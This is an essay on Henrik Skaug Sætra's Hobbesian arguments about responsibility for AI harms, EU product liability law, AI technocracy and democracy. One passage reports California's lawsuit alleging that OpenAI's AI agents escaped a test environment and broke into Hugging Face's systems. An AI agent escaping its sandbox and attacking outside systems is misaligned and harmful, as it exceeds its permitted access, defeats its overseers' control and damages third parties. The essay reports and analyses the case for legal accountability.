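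Sætra would say that such people are mistaken, as he says of AI practitioners who hold machines responsible partly because the machines are unpredictable. But his advice to point them to the responsible humans may not change their minds. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the losses and lowered their ratings of the user, while their ratings of the AI stayed much the same. In both versions, though, the developer had been careless, either skipping its security tests or ignoring what they revealed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would react to a careful developer, for whom the retribution gap is supposed to be widest. Nor did the researchers ask whether anyone should be punished, and blaming an AI in a questionnaire doesn't mean that someone rejects the legal system.

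Companies, which Sætra himself mentions, offer a better test. A firm may go bankrupt while the people the public blames for its conduct go free. Many people resent this, but societies with limited companies have long survived it. This is some reason to think thwarted anger over machines would be tolerable too. But limited liability machines would add to the strain, because the company could then go free as well.

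### Foreseeability in present law

European law already combines strict liability with some attention to what a maker could have known. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and software, including AI, counts as a product. The injured person must normally prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume them if they are likely. Sætra would go further and put the burden of proof on the maker of an opaque system from the start.

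The directive limits makers' liability in two ways. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a driverless car is not defective merely because it kills someone. A manufacturer can also generally escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. That protection is roughly what Matthias thought fair. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue people who were at fault in making or using AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

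California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state argues OpenAI is a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risks it took. These remedies are Hobbesian in Sætra's sense because they aim at future conduct and take away the gain from taking risks. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sounded much like Sætra when he announced the suit, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

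Yet Bonta's case relies on foreseeability, which Sætra thinks unnecessary. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". The two allegations are compatible. A company may be unable to predict what its agents will do next and still know that they can attack other people's computers and may well do so. Such a company is like Hobbes's carman, who didn't know whom his cart would hit.

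According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but unless the labs identified the problem only after July, it also supports the state's claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack.

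## Government by AI: Hobbes in Sætra's wider work

Sætra departs from Hobbes fairly often in the 2021 paper, and two of his other articles show that he does so on purpose. In both, he starts where Hobbes starts, but his argument leads to institutions that Hobbes would have rejected or never considered.

### Revising Hobbes

Hobbes concluded that people should submit to a sovereign whose power is "undivided and unlimited", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. In *Towards a Hobbesian liberal democracy through a Maslowian hierarchy of needs*, Sætra (2020) revises Hobbes's psychology and reaches liberal democracy instead. He draws on the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) arranged human needs in a hierarchy, in which a need usually appears only after people have satisfied a more basic one. A frightened person wants safety above all,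 as Hobbes thought. Sætra argues that once she is safe, her higher needs become her main motives, and she may demand liberty and self-determination. A government that wants order then has a reason to grant them.

This is less of a distortion than it sounds. Malcolm (2016), in *Thomas Hobbes*, finds in Hobbes both absolutism and hostility to democracy, but also several ideas that later writers used to build liberalism, including consent, natural rights and the state as a means of protecting people from oppressors. Still, Hobbes could reply that the desire for glory is one of the main causes of conflict, and that a people eager to rule itself needs restraining. Sætra's argument works only if refusing the demand for self-determination endangers order more than granting it does. His case for democracy also seems to weaken in a war or an epidemic, when people are frightened again.

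In the other article, Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, extends the social contract to the whole world. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Only the interests of individuals matter in themselves. A state is valuable only as far as it protects them.
2. Hobbes's state of nature already contains families, alliances and other groups, so the existence of states doesn't prove that people have escaped it.
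3. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the climate crisis show that a world of separate states leaves individuals in serious danger.
4. If a world government would protect them better, the reasons for having a state are also reasons for having a world government.

Hobbes himself didn't extend his argument to a world government. He thought that sovereigns were in a state of war with one another, but that this caused less misery than war between individuals because each sovereign kept his own subjects at work. Sætra answers that Hobbes exaggerated the misery of the state of nature for rhetorical effect, so the two conditions are more alike than they seem. He calls the resulting position "Hobbesian, but no longer Hobbes' own". He admits that states are unlikely to agree to a world government soon, and that creating one by conquest would probably increase the dangers it was meant to remove.

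Sætra takes the same approach in the 2021 paper. He judges institutions by the security they give individuals, so he won't let a government trade pedestrians' safety for growth. He also applies an old theory to a problem that other people consider new. He says that learning machines need no new theory of responsibility, much as he says in the world government article that the dangers of new technology should not be treated as novel challenges. And he is willing to drop Hobbes's conclusions while keeping his premises. This makes it harder to say what a Hobbesian view of AI would be, because the same premises might support an absolute ruler, a democracy, a world government or even government by a machine.

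### The magical decision box

Sætra (2020) considered that last possibility in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, published in the same year as the Maslow article. He imagines that a society finds a box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that its policies achieve the goals much better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reaches its answers, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

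The *magical decision box* stands in for a future AI system, and it lets Sætra set aside the question of whether such a system would work. His argument for using it has three premises:

1. People should judge policies by the fundamental moral values of their society, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. A society should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
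3. In certain areas of science, engineering and economic and social policy, AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies.

Sætra concludes that AI should have the power to discover and enact policies. He calls his defence of this view shallow because it has not yet faced any objections, and says that readers may consider the paper "null and void" if the third premise never comes true. He did not believe that the AI of 2020 could govern this way.

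The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Even if the box finds the best policies, a parliament could ask it for advice and then vote, so the argument must also show that the box should have the power to decide. One reason might be that parliament would sometimes reject good advice, but the strength of that reason depends on how often this would happen, which Sætra does not estimate.

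His division of labour, in which people choose the values and the box chooses the means, is also harder to maintain than it looks. Sætra mentions pandemic policy, where AI might weigh a society's tolerance for risk against the economic cost. Suppose that a long lockdown would save 400 lives at a cost of 3 billion and a short one 250 lives at a cost of 1 billion (all the figures are invented). The long lockdown saves 150 more lives for 2 billion more, or about 13 million for each extra life. The box chooses the short lockdown if people have set the value of saving a life at 10 million, and the long one if they have set it at 20 million. Agreeing that life and prosperity both matter doesn't settle the policy, because somebody still has to supply the number, and many people would not know what number they accepted until they saw which schools and shops would close as a result.

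### Legitimacy without participation

Sætra considers five objections to the defence: that people may need political activity to live well; that they may not regard a government as legitimate unless they take part in it; that machines may be unfit to make decisions that affect human welfare; that nobody can see how the machine reasons; and that it is unclear who would be accountable. In several replies, he compares the machine with existing practice. A ban on machines making decisions that affect people's welfare would rule out driverless cars and even brake assistance, and politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Danaher had objected that an existing problem is no reason to accept a worse version of it. Sætra replies that he claims only that the machine would improve on the present, not that it would be ideal. But citizens can question a human expert and perhaps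 catch her mistakes, and Sætra concedes that fearing errors nobody could detect or correct is different from fearing ordinary human error.

Sætra uses Hobbes to answer the objection about legitimacy, pointing out that for Hobbes legitimacy depends on security, not participation. On this view, a machine government that kept people safe might be legitimate even if nobody voted. The article's only other use of Hobbes is a sentence that cites him on the dangers of group decision-making.

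The reply doesn't quite meet the objection, which concerns what people will accept. Even if citizens would be mistaken, by Hobbes's standard, to reject a government that keeps them safe, they might still rebel against it. The argument in the Maslow article makes rebellion seem more likely, because the safer the machine kept citizens, the more they would want to govern themselves. Sætra doesn't rely on Hobbes here anyway. He says that an AI technocracy must ensure participation in some form, and his conclusion requires a democratic process for choosing society's values. *AI, democracy, and the importance of asking the right questions*, a 2021 article in the *AI & Ethics Journal*, is much bolder and recommends looking for ways to replace democratic systems with better alternatives.

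It may be a mistake to ask whether a machine's rule is legitimate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that the standards people use for human governments apply with less force to algorithmic decision-makers, which don't seem to be subject to the relevant norms. If so, both the demand for participation and the Hobbesian answer to it address the wrong question. An instrumentalist can simply ask whether the people who put the machine in charge had the right to do so.

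### Algorithms and Leviathan

Sætra's reply on legitimacy also cites König's *Dissecting the Algorithmic Leviathan* (2019), which compares Hobbes's sovereign with *algorithmic governance*, the use of algorithms to steer and coordinate society. König thinks the old figure of Leviathan can explain this seemingly new kind of steering. Both eliminate politics in the sense that they require people to comply and to give up contesting decisions, because contestation would get in the way of good results.

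That comparison could equally support an objection to the box. *Erasing Agonism* (2026) takes it further and argues that algorithmic governance suppresses contestation more than Hobbes's scheme does. (*Agonism* is the view that conflict is a lasting and legitimate part of politics.) If a sovereign forbids a demonstration, for example, people know about the ban and can defy it. But if an algorithm that ranks posts keeps them from hearing about the demonstration, they have no order to defy. Hobbes's subjects also keep the right to resist anyone who tries to kill them, including the sovereign.

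This example is a stronger objection to some kinds of algorithmic rule than to others. Sætra confines his 2020 argument mainly to *mandates*, or binding rules, and excludes personalised nudges based on detailed profiles. A tax set by the box would be as public as any other tax, and people could protest against it. But they couldn't dispute the reasons for it, since no one knows them, and a protest would matter only if some human could change the tax.

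### Who answers for the box?

Politicians are responsible for what their officials do. Sætra says in the 2020 article that this would not work for an AI technocracy, because nobody would assume that politicians controlled the machine as they control their officials. He suggests that the law could instead hold the system's producers responsible, or that a human council could supervise the machine and answer for it.

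The 2021 paper is consistent with only part of this. Sætra excuses the politicians for the same reason Matthias excused manufacturers, and he rejected that reason a year later. The argument from deployment implies that politicians who put an unpredictable machine in charge of taxes are as accountable for the results as the man who aimed a random gun at the street was for the shooting. They may be easier to hold accountable, because they will have voted on it.

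Holding the producers responsible has a different problem, because the magical box has no known producer. A real system would have one, and Sætra warns that putting AI in power partly means putting the companies that make it in power. But suppose a council tells a company's system to cut emissions, and the system raises fuel tax so sharply that rural hauliers go bankrupt. If the system did what the council asked, it is hard to see why the company should be responsible for the bankruptcies. The council chose the goal, decided to use the system and could have switched it off. Of Sætra's two candidates, the council fits the 2021 account better, at least when the machine has no defect.

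Under Hobbes's own theory, authorship wouldn't stop at the council. If the council is sovereign, the hauliers ruined by the tax are among its authors and can't accuse the council of injustice. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car is in a better position, because she never authorised the car. The machine's policies do have human owners under this theory, but the people who suffer from them can't hold anyone to account.

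Sætra avoids this result by departing from Hobbes again. He proposes a "constitutionally limited AI" whose direction and goals come from a council, and he wants the process for choosing values to be democratic. He also requires human backup and monitoring for bias and other unintended effects. People must be able to step in during a crisis, because many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour had trouble when Covid-19 changed it. Hobbes could accept limits on the machine, which would be something like a minister serving a sovereign, but nothing in his theory makes the council answerable to voters.

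### Defending the democratic process

In 2020 Sætra relied heavily on a project called WeBuildAI to show that people could still take part in politics. Its participants helped design an algorithm that made transporting donated food more efficient and, in people's view, fairer. Sætra thought this pointed to "massive popular participation" in shaping algorithms. He was much less impressed by 2022, when Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh mentioned the same project in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* and said that participatory coding without something like deliberation would be a "hollow form of democratization".

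Their main complaint is that AI researchers reduce democracy to finding the policy that most people prefer. One system they criticise, which its developers called "Democratic AI", used machine learning to design an economic mechanism that a majority would vote for. Sætra and colleagues argue that democracy also needs leaders who can make strategic choices and organisations that speak for different groups, and that people may change their minds when they deliberate, so a system that only adds up existing preferences misses part of what democracy does. They write that "politics as a concept is not akin to chess", whereas in 2020 Sætra had written that most problems of politics are "highly complicated optimisation problems".

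In a 2023 seminar at the University of Oslo, Sætra still argued that none of the five objections defeats AI technocracy if the conditions on control and goals are met. But he now concluded that people who value democracy may need stronger arguments for it. In the 2020 article, he had deliberately taken no position on whether democracy is valuable in itself, partly to make democracy's supporters explain why it is good. He gives his own explanation in *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, an essay written after the arrival of ChatGPT. If democracy is valuable only because it makes good decisions, he argues, it will become harder to defend as AI improves. But deliberation also makes citizens curious about one another and leads them to try to understand people they find puzzling. He therefore thinks AI should help people deliberate without doing it for them.

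He develops this view in his book *How to Save Democracy from AI*, which he discussed in the September 2025 Pondering AI podcast episode *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*. One of his examples is the Habermas machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher of deliberative democracy. It collects people's views and drafts a statement they can all support. In DeepMind's study, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Sætra objects that this is deliberation "without a single human being interacting with another human being". The participants may like the statement without knowing what the others wanted.

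He also says that people keep re-establishing their goals through the democratic process. This is a larger change than his doubts about WeBuildAI, because the 2020 defence depends on people choosing the values before the machine chooses the policies. If the citizens in the lockdown example discover what they value by arguing over particular closures, they can't hand those arguments to the machine and keep only the choice of values. Sætra still wants humans to set the direction of society, but he now thinks this takes much more politics than the 2020 article allowed for.

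Hobbes has little visible influence on this later work. The 2022 comment on democracy doesn't mention him. In the interview, Sætra lists not having to "live in fear of violent death" among the basic things people want from politics. The phrase is Hobbes's, but Sætra doesn't name him, and one phrase is weak evidence of influence. Defending democracy for its own sake is awkward for a Hobbesian who values institutions only for the security they provide, because an AI that kept people safer than a democracy does would then be the better government. The Maslow article offers a partial solution, since people who are safe but have no say may threaten order, so a Hobbesian government would need to let them take part. Sætra doesn't make this connection in the interview, and it would still justify participation only as a means to order.

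Sætra raises accountability again in the interview when he discusses governments that replace officials with chatbots. "Who's accountable? Who's the state?" he asks. Under the 2021 paper's account, the agency that deployed the chatbot is accountable. Suppose the chatbot tells a woman that she qualifies for housing support, she signs a lease, and the agency then refuses to pay. The agency can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what the chatbot would tell her.

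But Sætra also asks whom a citizen can turn to for meaningful human contact with the state. Compensation wouldn't give the woman that. She may want an official who can explain the refusal and listen to her objections, which is closer to answerability than to accountability. The 2021 paper focuses mainly on accountability. That focus was reasonable for a car that runs over pedestrians, where somebody has to bear the cost, but it leaves out much of what citizens want from a government.
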